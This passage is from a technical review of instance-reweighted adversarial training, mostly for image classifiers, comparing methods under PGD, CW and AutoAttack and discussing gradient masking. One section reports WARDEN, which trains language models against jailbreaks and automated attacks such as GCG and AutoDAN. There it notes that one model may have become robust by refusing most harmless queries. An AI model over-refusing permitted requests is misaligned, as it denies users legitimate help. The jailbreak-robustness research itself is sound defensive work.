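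Kanai and colleagues also checked the predicted ratio of 2 by training networks with each loss on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average margin with OVR was 1.87 times the margin with cross-entropy at the last epoch. The ratio was 1.78 on a wide network, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the simple problem explains real training well.

The match may be partly coincidence, because the ratio approaches 2 slowly. With ten classes and equal weights, the formulas give cross-entropy a slightly larger margin than OVR until the margin reaches about 3.6, and the ratio is still only 1.54 when the cross-entropy margin is 10. AT's average margin on ResNet-18 was 3.66 in the main experiments, and at that margin the formulas give a ratio of about 1. OVR evidently produces larger margins in practice, but the limit in the theorem doesn't explain why.

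The individual gradients suggest another reason. In the ten-class example, with a true logit of 1.0, a runner-up at 0.8 and eight others at 0.2, cross-entropy pushes the true logit up with a strength of 0.82, the runner-up down with 0.15 and each of the others down with 0.08. The corresponding strengths for OVR are 0.27, 0.69 and 0.55. The margin initially widens at about the same rate under both losses, but OVR pushes every wrong logit down much harder. In a network, where the logits share parameters, this could matter more than how fast a single margin would grow if the logits moved independently.

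### SOVR, which switches losses

SOVR, short for switching one-vs-the-rest, uses OVR only for the hardest images in each batch:

1. Attack every image with ordinary ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy.
2. Rank the attacked images by logit margin.
3. Use OVR, multiplied by a constant λ, for the M per cent with the smallest margins.
4. Use ordinary cross-entropy, with full weight, for the rest.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, M was 40 and λ, which is unrelated to GAIRAT's λ, was 0.4. OVR is about four times as large as cross-entropy for random logits, so the low λ does not mean that hard images count for less. The ranking adds almost no computation.

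Using OVR for all images increased the training margins further but made robustness worse. As M rose, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened, and accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at M = 40. Larger training margins therefore help only if they carry over to new images.

The table below gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, before the slash and the average margin on attacked training images after it. EWAT gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions. All figures are from Kanai and colleagues.

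| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 48.0 / 3.66 | 51.9 / 6.96 | 45.6 / 7.55 | 23.7 / 2.41 |
| MART | 46.9 / 3.46 | 50.4 / 5.65 | 46.9 / 8.08 | 23.9 / 1.76 |
| MMA | 37.2 / −0.56 | 43.1 / 2.73 | 41.0 / 4.31 | 18.4 / −2.07 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 / 0.26 | 41.8 / 0.72 | 37.6 / 3.91 | 19.8 / 0.68 |
| MAIL-AT | 39.6 / 0.03 | 43.3 / 0.20 | 41.2 / 1.17 | 16.7 / −0.68 |
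| EWAT | 48.2 / 2.25 | 51.6 / 5.69 | 47.6 / 9.32 | 23.5 / 1.36 |
| SOVR | 49.4 / 4.34 | 53.1 / 8.56 | 48.5 / 7.59 | 24.3 / 2.44 |

SOVR beats AT by 1.4 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and its clean accuracy is within a point of AT's. Its results reverse GAIRAT's pattern, because under 100-step PGD, where GAIRAT has a large lead over AT, SOVR is 1.6 points behind AT on ResNet-18.

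Kanai and colleagues searched a grid of values for SOVR's M and λ but used one setting each for GAIRAT and MAIL, so tuning may have helped SOVR. They did try two learning rates for the other methods and kept the better one. SOVR was never clearly worse than AT in the sweeps over M and λ, so its lead probably doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

Average margin is only loosely related to robustness. GAIRAT and MAIL have small margins and low accuracy, and SOVR has the largest margins on CIFAR-10. But on SVHN, SOVR's average margin is almost the same as AT's, and EWAT's is well above both. On ResNet-18, EWAT matches AT's accuracy with a 39% smaller margin.

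There are several possible reasons for this. A few very confident images can dominate the average margin without adding to robustness. The margins come from the last epoch, while the accuracies come from the best checkpoint. EWAT also had its second learning-rate cut at epoch 105 instead of 150, which may have left its margins less time to grow. The average margin also leaves out the gradients, which the guarantee depends on as well. SOVR's gradients were about the same size as AT's, so its larger margins are not just the result of larger logits.

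### SOVR with TRADES and synthetic data

TRADES does about as well as SOVR under AutoAttack. It scored 48.8% and 52.9% on the two CIFAR-10 networks, 49.4% on SVHN and 23.2% on CIFAR-100. SOVR scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, lower on SVHN and higher on CIFAR-100.

TSOVR combines the two methods by replacing the cross-entropy on clean images in TRADES with SOVR's mixture of losses and leaving the KL term unchanged. Kanai and colleagues also combined SOVR with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training; with SEAT, which averages the parameters over the course of training; and with the addition of a million synthetic images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

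| Base method | Data and network | Without SOVR | With SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| TRADES | SVHN, ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| AT with AWP | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| SEAT | CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
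| AT with synthetic images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| TRADES with synthetic images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

Every combination improved, but some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. TSOVR had lower clean accuracy than TRADES, by about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, so part of its gain may come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With synthetic images, TSOVR matched SOVR's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was two points lower.

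The gains persisted when the test budget was larger than the training budget. On ResNet-18 at 12/255, one and a half times the usual budget, AT scored 28.6%, SOVR 30.3% and TSOVR 31.9%.

### MART and MMA under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues group MART and MMA with GAIRAT and MAIL because all four methods treat hard images differently from easy ones. The AutoAttack results don't support putting MART in this group.

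Other measurements of MART are more favourable than theirs. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found MART slightly ahead of AT on CIFAR-10 and further ahead on CIFAR-100. The table compares results for ResNet-18.

| Data | Measured by | AT | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kanai and colleagues | 48.0 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Qizhou Wang and colleagues | 44.90 | 48.40 |
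| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 45.83 | 46.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ngnawé and colleagues | 36.91 | 39.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Kanai and colleagues | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 22.79 | 24.61 |

On WRN-34-10, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 49.11% for MART and 46.26% for AT, while the SOVR paper reports 50.4% for MART and 51.9% for AT. AT's score on ResNet-18 varies by eleven points between groups, so the choice of baseline matters more than any difference between the two methods. MART is at least roughly as robust as AT. This is consistent with MART's average margins, which are close to AT's on ResNet-18 despite the single peak in the histogram, and with its design, which applies the weight only to the KL term.

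Wu and colleagues also measured 46.82% for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10, a point above AT, which contradicts the other groups' results. But GAIRAT led by only 0.6 points under 100-step PGD in their test, compared with at least 2.6 in the others, so the weights probably had little effect in that run.

MMA also loses much of its accuracy under AutoAttack, but seemingly for a different reason from GAIRAT. For each correctly classified image, MMA searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, and trains on the perturbed image if the perturbation is below a limit. In the tests by Kanai and colleagues, this limit was about four times the usual budget. A third of MMA's objective is ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, and it had the highest clean accuracy of the methods in their main comparison.

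On ResNet-18, MMA scored 51.0% under the CW attack, a point above AT, but only 37.2% under AutoAttack. The switch from cross-entropy to CW that exposed GAIRAT's weakness barely affected MMA. Kanai and colleagues found that MMA had the largest gradients of the methods they tested. By the Lipschitz argument, large gradients can make even a moderate margin unsafe. On SVHN, for example, MMA's average margin was 4.31, but its accuracy was 4.6 points below AT's.

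Two other groups confirm MMA's weakness. Ngnawé and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 41.44% for MMA on WRN-28-4. Fakorede and colleagues' method with variable budgets beat MMA by only 2.24 points under PGD-20 but by 9.56 under AutoAttack.

### High entropy as a rival explanation

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

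It is zero when one class has all the probability, and $\log 10$, or 2.30, when ten classes share it equally.

In the 2021 workshop paper *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, Kim, Tack and colleagues attributed the weakness of earlier reweighting methods to high entropy. They observed that these methods cause attacked images from different classes to have overlapping features (the internal representations from which a network computes its logits). The overlap produces more high-entropy images, whose predicted class is easy to change, especially with a targeted attack. In a later version, *Rethinking the Entropy of Instance in Adversarial Training* (2023), they concluded that the methods' strong results under PGD reflect "a false sense of robustness".

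Their remedy, EWAT, gives more weight to high-entropy images so that training makes the network more certain about them. As Kanai and colleagues describe it, EWAT multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image by

$$1+\frac{H(p(x'))}{\text{average }H\text{ in the batch}} .$$

Every image therefore keeps a weight of at least 1, half the average weight of 2. The next table shows the weights for a batch of four attacked images with ten classes each. If the description lists only some classes, the others share the remaining probability equally.

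| Attacked image | Entropy | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class at 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 15.5% |
| True class and one rival at 0.50 each | 0.69 | 1.84 | 22.9% |
| The earlier ten-class example | 2.25 | 3.71 | 46.4% |
| True class at 0.02, one rival at 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.21 | 15.1% |

The network's prediction for the last image is confident and wrong, so its entropy is low and EWAT gives the image the smallest weight in the batch. MAIL-AT would give it about 99% of the total weight, which would do far more harm if the label is wrong.

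In the tests by Kanai and colleagues, EWAT improved on AT only on SVHN, by two points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the differences were within the variation between runs. EWAT's weights average 2, so it also doubles the loss, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate with weaker weight decay. This change in scale may explain part of the gain on SVHN.

Later work has used entropy as a weight in adversarial distillation, where a student network learns from the outputs of a robust teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the teacher's entropy on the student's attacked images to give less weight to its overconfident predictions. This worked better than weighting by entropy on clean images.

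### Are margin and entropy separate causes?

Margin and entropy are both computed from the logits, and high entropy requires a small margin. With ten classes, a correct prediction with a margin of 7 has more than 99% of the probability, so its entropy is below 0.07. When the margin is small, entropy can still vary widely. A tie between two classes has a margin of zero and an entropy of 0.69 if the other classes have no probability, while a tie between all ten has an entropy of 2.30.

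Kanai and colleagues argue that the margin is more closely related to robustness, because the prediction changes exactly when the margin becomes negative. An attack succeeds if a single wrong class scores higher than the true one, regardless of the probabilities of the remaining classes.

Entropy may better explain why PGD missed so many adversarial examples. It is high when many classes are close, which is when the cross-entropy and CW losses differ most. Small margins could explain much of GAIRAT's low accuracy under AutoAttack, and high entropy could explain much of its misleadingly high accuracy under PGD.

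Neither the margin nor the entropy can cause weakness on its own, because rescaling the logits changes both without changing true robustness. Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by 10 would raise its average margin on the wide network from 0.72 to 7.2, slightly above AT's, and lower its entropy. The margin relative to the logits' gradients does not change with rescaling, which is why the proxy for potentially misclassified images is better evidence than the histograms alone.

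The results for SOVR don't show which of the two explanations is right either. OVR pushes down the logit of every wrong class, so it tends to lower entropy as it increases the margin.

Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence against entropy as a cause. They added to TRADES a reward for high entropy on clean images. With the best KL coefficient for each method, AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 48.53% to 49.04%, and clean accuracy from 79.42% to 81.23%. Rewarding high entropy on attacked images instead gave nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy, 48.9%.

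The gain in robustness is small, and it appeared only with a KL coefficient of 21 instead of 9. At a coefficient of 9, the reward lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.82%. Encouraging high entropy therefore does not improve robustness by itself, but it need not cause a drop nearly as large as GAIRAT's.

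## Weights that are learned or derived from a worst-case objective

The weighting methods described so far use hand-chosen formulas and constants. To avoid this, other researchers have trained a small network to set the weights or derived them from an objective that assumes the worst mixture of training images. Learned weights may bring small gains under AutoAttack. Worst-case weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight to nine points under PGD but hardly at all under AutoAttack. The highest AutoAttack scores come from more data, larger networks and longer training.

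### Learning the weights from held-out images

Holtz, Weng and Mishne introduced BiLAW (bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting) in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*. A small network with one hidden layer sets each training image's weight from the image's multi-class margin, which lists $p_y-p_j$ for every class $j$. If the first of four classes is correct and the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the list is 0, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.58. MAIL's margin keeps only the 0.30. The position of the zero also identifies the true class, so the network can weight cats differently from ships.

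BiLAW trains the two networks on different images. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on attacked training image $i$, $\Delta_i$ for its multi-class margin and μ for the parameters of the weighting network, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i \omega_{\mu^*}(\Delta_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mu^*\in\arg\min_\mu\ L_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\theta(\mu)\big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on attacked held-out images, all with equal weight, and $\theta(\mu)$ is the classifier that results from training with the weights that μ produces. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the classifier for every candidate μ, so BiLAW alternates short steps:

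1. Take a trial step on the classifier with the current weights.
2. Attack a batch of held-out images, compute the trial classifier's loss on them, and adjust the weighting network to lower that loss.
3. Go back to the classifier as it was before the trial step, and take the real step with the new weights.

The second step works because the trial step depends on the weights. With a step size of η, the trial parameters are $\tilde\theta=\theta-\eta\sum_j w_j\nabla\ell_j(\theta)$, and therefore

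$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{val}}(\tilde\theta)}{\partial w_j}=-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\tilde\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta).$$

An image should get more weight if its gradient points the same way as the average gradient of the held-out images, because a step that lowers the loss on that image then also lowers the average loss on the held-out images. It should get less weight if its gradient points the opposite way.

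BiLAW measures which images matter instead of guessing, but it does so by attacking held-out images with PGD, the same attack it uses on the training images. It therefore learns which weights help against PGD, and nothing in the procedure penalises weights that leave the network vulnerable to a CW attack.

### BiLAW's results

Holtz and colleagues tested a six-layer network and a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 before the slash and under AutoAttack after it. The "alignment weights" variant has no weighting network and makes each weight proportional to the agreement between the two gradients.

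| Method | Small network | WRN-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 45.6 / 42.9 | 52.0 / 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 55.6 / 40.7 | 56.8 / 43.4 |
| Alignment weights | 52.2 / 40.6 | 52.8 / 42.9 |
| BiLAW | 55.4 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 51.4 |
| TRADES | 54.8 / 51.7 | 53.9 / 52.1 |
| BiLAW-TRADES | 56.2 / 52.6 | 57.4 / 53.6 |

BiLAW beats AT under AutoAttack by 2.4 and 3.4 points, which are about a quarter and two thirds of its respective gains under PGD. Like GAIRAT, the alignment weights produce a gain under PGD and a loss under AutoAttack, so using held-out images does not prevent the problem by itself. The weighting network may help because it has to give similar weights to images with similar margins, which smooths out noise in the individual gradients.

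The AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. BiLAW-TRADES leads TRADES by 9 and 15 images. BiLAW also used a second set of held-out images to decide when to stop training. If the AT networks trained to the last epoch, robust overfitting would account for part of their deficit. Kanai and colleagues and the VIR paper both report 51.9% for AT on the slightly deeper WRN-34-10, above BiLAW's 51.4%.

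The choice of baseline matters for BiLAW-TRADES too. On the wide network, BiLAW-TRADES reaches 87.1% clean accuracy, four points above TRADES with a KL coefficient of 6. But with a coefficient of 5, TRADES reached 86.9% on clean images and 57.6% under PGD, almost the same as BiLAW-TRADES. Such a small change in the coefficient should not add almost four points to both figures, so the weaker baseline probably came from a poor run. BiLAW-TRADES still leads by 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

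Results on easier data are mixed. On MNIST with a small convolutional network, BiLAW scored 91.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 93.7% for AT. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, BiLAW scored half a percentage point higher than AT.

One ablation bears on GAIRAT's claim that the loss is a poor guide to which images matter. The classifier scored 56.9% under PGD when the weighting network received only the loss on the attacked image, compared with 57.4% with the multi-class margin and 54.6% with the single margin that MAIL uses. The loss therefore seems to provide most of the useful information, at least for resisting PGD.

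Training BiLAW took 104 hours. Using a one-step attack for the weighting network cut this to 40 hours and lowered PGD accuracy by 0.3 points. A weighting network trained alongside the small classifier also worked on the wide one without further training, giving 56.2% accuracy under PGD. A learned weight function can apparently be reused much like a hand-made formula.

### Weights from a worst-case objective

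*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights from distributionally robust optimisation rather than learning them. This approach trains a model for the least favourable mixture of its training data instead of the average. Like VIR, the paper's method, DONE, was partly a response to adversarially trained networks being more accurate on some classes than on others.

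Imagine an opponent who sets the weights of $M$ attacked images to make the total loss as large as possible. Left alone, the opponent would put all the weight on the image with the largest loss, and training would become unstable. DONE therefore charges the opponent for moving away from equal weights, in proportion to the KL divergence:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\ell_i-r\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\log(Mw_i),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

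The constant $r$ sets the price. To find the best weights, add a Lagrange multiplier ν for the condition that they sum to 1 and set the derivative with respect to each $w_i$ to zero:

$$\ell_i-r\big(\log(Mw_i)+1\big)-\nu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}} .$$

The weights are thus a softmax of the losses, with $r$ as the temperature. Putting them back into the objective leaves a single expression for the classifier to minimize:

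$$r\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\ell_i/r}\Big).$$

At a very high temperature $r$, the objective is the average loss, as in AT. As $r$ approaches zero, it becomes the largest loss in the training set.

For cross-entropy, where $\ell=-\log p_y$, the weight is proportional to $p_y^{-1/r}$, which at $r=1$ is the inverse of the true class's probability. The table gives each image's share of the total weight in a batch of four attacked images.

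| True class's probability | Loss | Share, r = 10 | Share, r = 1 | Share, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 22.7% | 6.9% | 0.00000003% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 23.7% | 10.3% | 0.000002% |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 25.3% | 20.7% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 28.3% | 62.1% | 99.998% |

The average loss in this batch is 1.03. The objective is 1.07 at $r=10$, 1.39 at $r=1$ and 2.16 at $r=0.1$, where it is close to the largest single loss.

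DONE uses all three temperatures over 60 epochs of training, starting with $r=10$ and switching to $r=1$ at epoch 40 and $r=0.1$ at epoch 50. The first 40 epochs resemble GAIRAT's burn-in period, and in the last ten the weights are steeper than even MAIL-AT's. Computing the exact weights would require the losses of the whole training set, so DONE keeps a running average of $e^{\ell/r}$ over recent batches and divides by that average instead.

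Sow and colleagues criticise earlier weights as heuristic and prove that their own algorithm converges. The proof does not show that the trained model is robust, and it assumes that the attack on each image has a single best solution. The derivation also leaves the temperature to be chosen, and this choice greatly affects the weights.

"Worst case" here refers to the mixture of images. The losses still come from the training attack, so DONE, like GAIRAT, fails to identify images on which only a different attack would fool the model.

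### DONE under AutoAttack

The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 before the slash and under AutoAttack after it. One version of DONE searches for the training perturbation with ordinary PGD steps, and the other uses the Adam optimiser. STL10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Data | AT | DONE-PGD | DONE-ADAM |
|---|---|---|---|
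| CIFAR-10 | 49.29 / 45.22 | 58.71 / 44.41 | 58.51 / 44.20 |
| SVHN | 57.82 / 46.27 | 66.20 / 48.32 | 65.72 / 49.13 |
| STL10 | 36.28 / 32.58 | 40.23 / 33.71 | 39.70 / 34.59 |
| GTSRB | 59.65 / 57.83 | 60.16 / 57.25 | 60.05 / 57.70 |

On CIFAR-10, both versions gain more than nine points over AT under PGD and lose about one point under AutoAttack. A third version, which takes gradient steps without the sign function, did best under AutoAttack with 45.58%, only 0.36 points above AT. Three of the four groups that retested GAIRAT measured about 48% for AT on this kind of network, so that small lead depends on a weak baseline.

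DONE still does better than the hand-made weights of GAIRAT and MAIL, which scored 41.10% and 44.08% under AutoAttack in the same tests. The steep weights may do less harm because they apply only to the last ten epochs. A run with $r=0.1$ from the start would test this.

The gains of two to three points on SVHN are more convincing, because AT's 46.27% is consistent with other groups' results and DONE-ADAM's 49.13% is close to what Kanai and colleagues found for TRADES and SOVR.

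DONE's main purpose was to help the weakest classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in the weakest 30% of classes rose from 28.35% with AT to about 40% with all three versions of DONE. But this was measured under PGD, where GAIRAT and MAIL also raise accuracy in the weakest classes, to about 37%. A breakdown by class under AutoAttack would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Worst-case weights for language models

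The same weights have reached adversarial training for language models, where the attacker tries to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which builds on methods that perturb a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. Each training example pairs a harmful prompt with a desired and an undesired response. The attack makes the undesired response more likely, and training then favours the desired one. WARDEN leaves the attack alone and changes only how the losses are combined:

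$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

Apart from the first term, this is DONE's objective with a temperature of λ + κ. The symbols have new meanings here. κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and ε limits the KL divergence of the weights from uniform. WARDEN finds the temperature that fits this limit instead of following a fixed schedule. It either solves for λ in every batch or learns λ along with the model.

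In an ablation on one model, a limit of about 0.1 worked best, and larger values made the model easier to attack. For the batch of four images above, a limit of 0.1 would give a temperature of about 1.9 and put 44% of the weight on the hardest image, a far milder weighting than in DONE's final stage.

Yiwei Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on 40 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They used direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes the model comply. The next table shows the average success rate of these attacks and the score on 40 harmless queries, which the model should answer. CAT and CAPO are existing training methods. Each cell shows the result without WARDEN, then a slash, then the result with WARDEN (solving for λ).

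| Model | Base method | Attack success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.12 / 20.63 | 97.5 / 95 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.62 / 12.13 | 97.5 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.00 / 5.75 | 100 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.63 / 6.50 | 97.5 / 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.50 / 6.25 | 90 / 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.25 / 4.50 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0.00 / 0.13 | 85 / 97.5 |

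This is a better test than PGD was for GAIRAT, because CAT and CAPO train on perturbed embeddings, while the test attacks change the text itself. The largest gain, on Mistral-7B with CAPO, came with little loss on harmless queries. But on Zephyr-7B with CAPO, the score on harmless queries fell by half, so much of the apparent robustness may be a tendency to refuse everything.

With 40 prompts, one extra success by GCG moves its rate by 2.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The results also depend heavily on the temperature λ. In the ablation on Mistral-7B with CAPO, fixing λ at 5 raised the average attack success rate to 53.6%, which is worse than with no weighting. Yiwei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard training examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

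### Methods that favour easier examples

Two other methods weight examples in the opposite direction. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* aims to make a network correct for most random perturbations of an image instead of all. An image counts as nearly safe even if some perturbation causes a mistake, as long as random noise almost never produces it. Training uses noisy adversarial examples with weights proportional to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so the largest losses count least. These weights have the same form as DONE's, with the sign of the temperature reversed.

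The suggested β is only 0.001, because a large value would almost eliminate the hard examples. At 0.001, the four images in the batch would be weighted almost equally, from 25.02% for the easiest to 24.97% for the hardest.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under the largest random perturbations rose from 77.03% with AT to 80.62%, while accuracy under CW fell from 44.94% to 30.51%. Without the weights, the figures were 79.81% and 30.34%, so nearly all the change came from the new training examples. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, the weights appeared to add 3.1 points against random perturbations. That gain is surprisingly large for weights so close to equal, and may be due to chance differences between runs. The main comparison includes PGD and CW, which differ from the training attack, but omits AutoAttack.

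Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, kept equal weights and added a reward for images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The reward is three times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(p_k-p_y)^2},$$

which grows as the true class pulls ahead of the others. Images that the attack fools get only the usual cross-entropy. The images that GAIRAT nearly discards therefore get an extra push.

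The results also reverse GAIRAT's pattern. On WRN-34-10, accuracy rose by 0.46 points under PGD-20, from 56.32% to 56.78%, and by 1.65 points under AutoAttack, from 51.92% to 53.57%. MAIL scored 47.11% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. Accuracy under CW rose by 2.54 points and ended up higher than under PGD. It was 3.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW, so testing with CW alone would have overstated the improvement.

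### The AutoAttack record on CIFAR-10

The weighting methods that train only on CIFAR-10's own images score about 55% or less under AutoAttack at the usual budget, which is typical of the field. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench and found an average score of 53.44%. MeanSparse had the highest score, 75.28%, and classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best network without adversarial training.

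That record is misleading, because AutoAttack overestimated the network's robustness. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operator that removes small variations in its internal features. RobustBench also lists the result of APGD combined with BPDA, which replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This attack lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks the network second, behind the same network without the operator, which has 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the unmodified network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first.

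Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 using 300 million synthetic images. This network is much deeper and wider than those in the GAIRAT studies. The leaderboard's description mentions no instance weights.

A network outside the leaderboard's top three has a higher score. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), report 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They used ordinary TRADES without instance weights and trained a vision transformer, a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, mostly on images from a diffusion model. Their intermediate results show where the accuracy came from:

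| Network | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 71.31 |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 72.17 |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 72.52 |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 74.97 |

The generated images mattered even more. Juntao Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% when they used only CIFAR-10's own images and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated. By comparison, VIR's weights added half a percentage point under AutoAttack to a network trained with 20 million generated images.

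## Whether gradient masking explains the drop, and which tests detect it

Gradient masking explains why GAIRAT and MAIL looked more robust than ordinary adversarial training (AT) under PGD, but not why they are less robust than AT under stronger attacks. Masking hides adversarial examples from an attack but does not create new ones. If a network had AT's true robustness and some masking, its robust accuracy would fall to AT's level once an attack got past the masking, but GAIRAT's falls well below that level.

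The ResNet-18 results from Kanai and colleagues give a rough size for each part. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT was 9.5 points ahead of AT under 100-step PGD and 10.3 points behind under AutoAttack. About half of this 20-point swing is GAIRAT's false lead under PGD, and the other half is a real loss of robustness compared with AT. AT's AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on its robustness, but the bound seems tight, since the second ensemble that Fakorede and colleagues ran lowered the score by less than 0.2 points.

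### The standard signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that a defence is masking its gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, and accuracy stays above zero even with a very large perturbation budget. GAIRAT and MAIL show only some of these signs.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks in a single step, using the sign of the gradient. As expected, it was weaker than PGD against both GAIRAT and AT, but Kanai and colleagues found a surprisingly small difference for GAIRAT. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy was 63.1% under FGSM and 62.0% under 100-step PGD, while AT's fell from 57.6% to 52.5%. Fakorede and colleagues found a more normal gap of 5.3 points for GAIRAT, compared with 6.3 for AT, so this sign of gradient masking depends on the training run.

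Gradient-free attacks are a much clearer test for gradient masking. Both groups ran SPSA for 100 iterations, with 256 samples per gradient estimate. These estimates are noisy, so SPSA should normally be weaker than an attack that computes the gradient exactly.

The table shows accuracy under SPSA minus accuracy under PGD, and accuracy under SPSA minus accuracy under CW. A negative number means SPSA was the stronger attack. All results are from Kanai and colleagues.

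| Data and network | AT | GAIRAT | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +4.3 / +6.8 | −14.6 / +7.4 | −5.9 / +7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +5.7 / +6.8 | −10.8 / +7.7 | −3.0 / +7.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | +5.1 / +8.0 | −11.6 / +8.2 | −5.9 / +8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.6 / +3.7 | −0.1 / +4.0 | −1.4 / +3.6 |

GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is more than ten points lower under SPSA than under PGD, and Kanai and colleagues conclude that the weighting methods improve robustness "by obfuscating gradients". Fakorede and colleagues more cautiously suggest the same about GAIRAT. On their wide network, GAIRAT scored 57.09% under PGD, 51.97% under Square Attack and 52.15% under SPSA. Their MAIL network shows little sign of masking, since its scores under the three attacks were within a point of one another.

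However, SPSA and Square Attack differ from PGD in two ways. They don't use the model's gradients, and in their standard forms they try to reduce the logit margin, while PGD tries to raise the cross-entropy. If SPSA lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the reason could be either that it avoids the model's gradients or that it uses a better loss.

The comparison with CW avoids this problem because CW also attacks the margin. Exact gradients then beat estimated ones against every method, by almost the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the advantage is 6.8 points against AT, 7.4 to 7.7 against GAIRAT and 7.0 to 7.3 against MAIL. Fakorede and colleagues report similar results on the wide network, with 5.9, 7.2 and 8.0 points. The logits of a GAIRAT network thus have gradients about as useful to an attacker as those of an AT network, but ordinary PGD uses them poorly.

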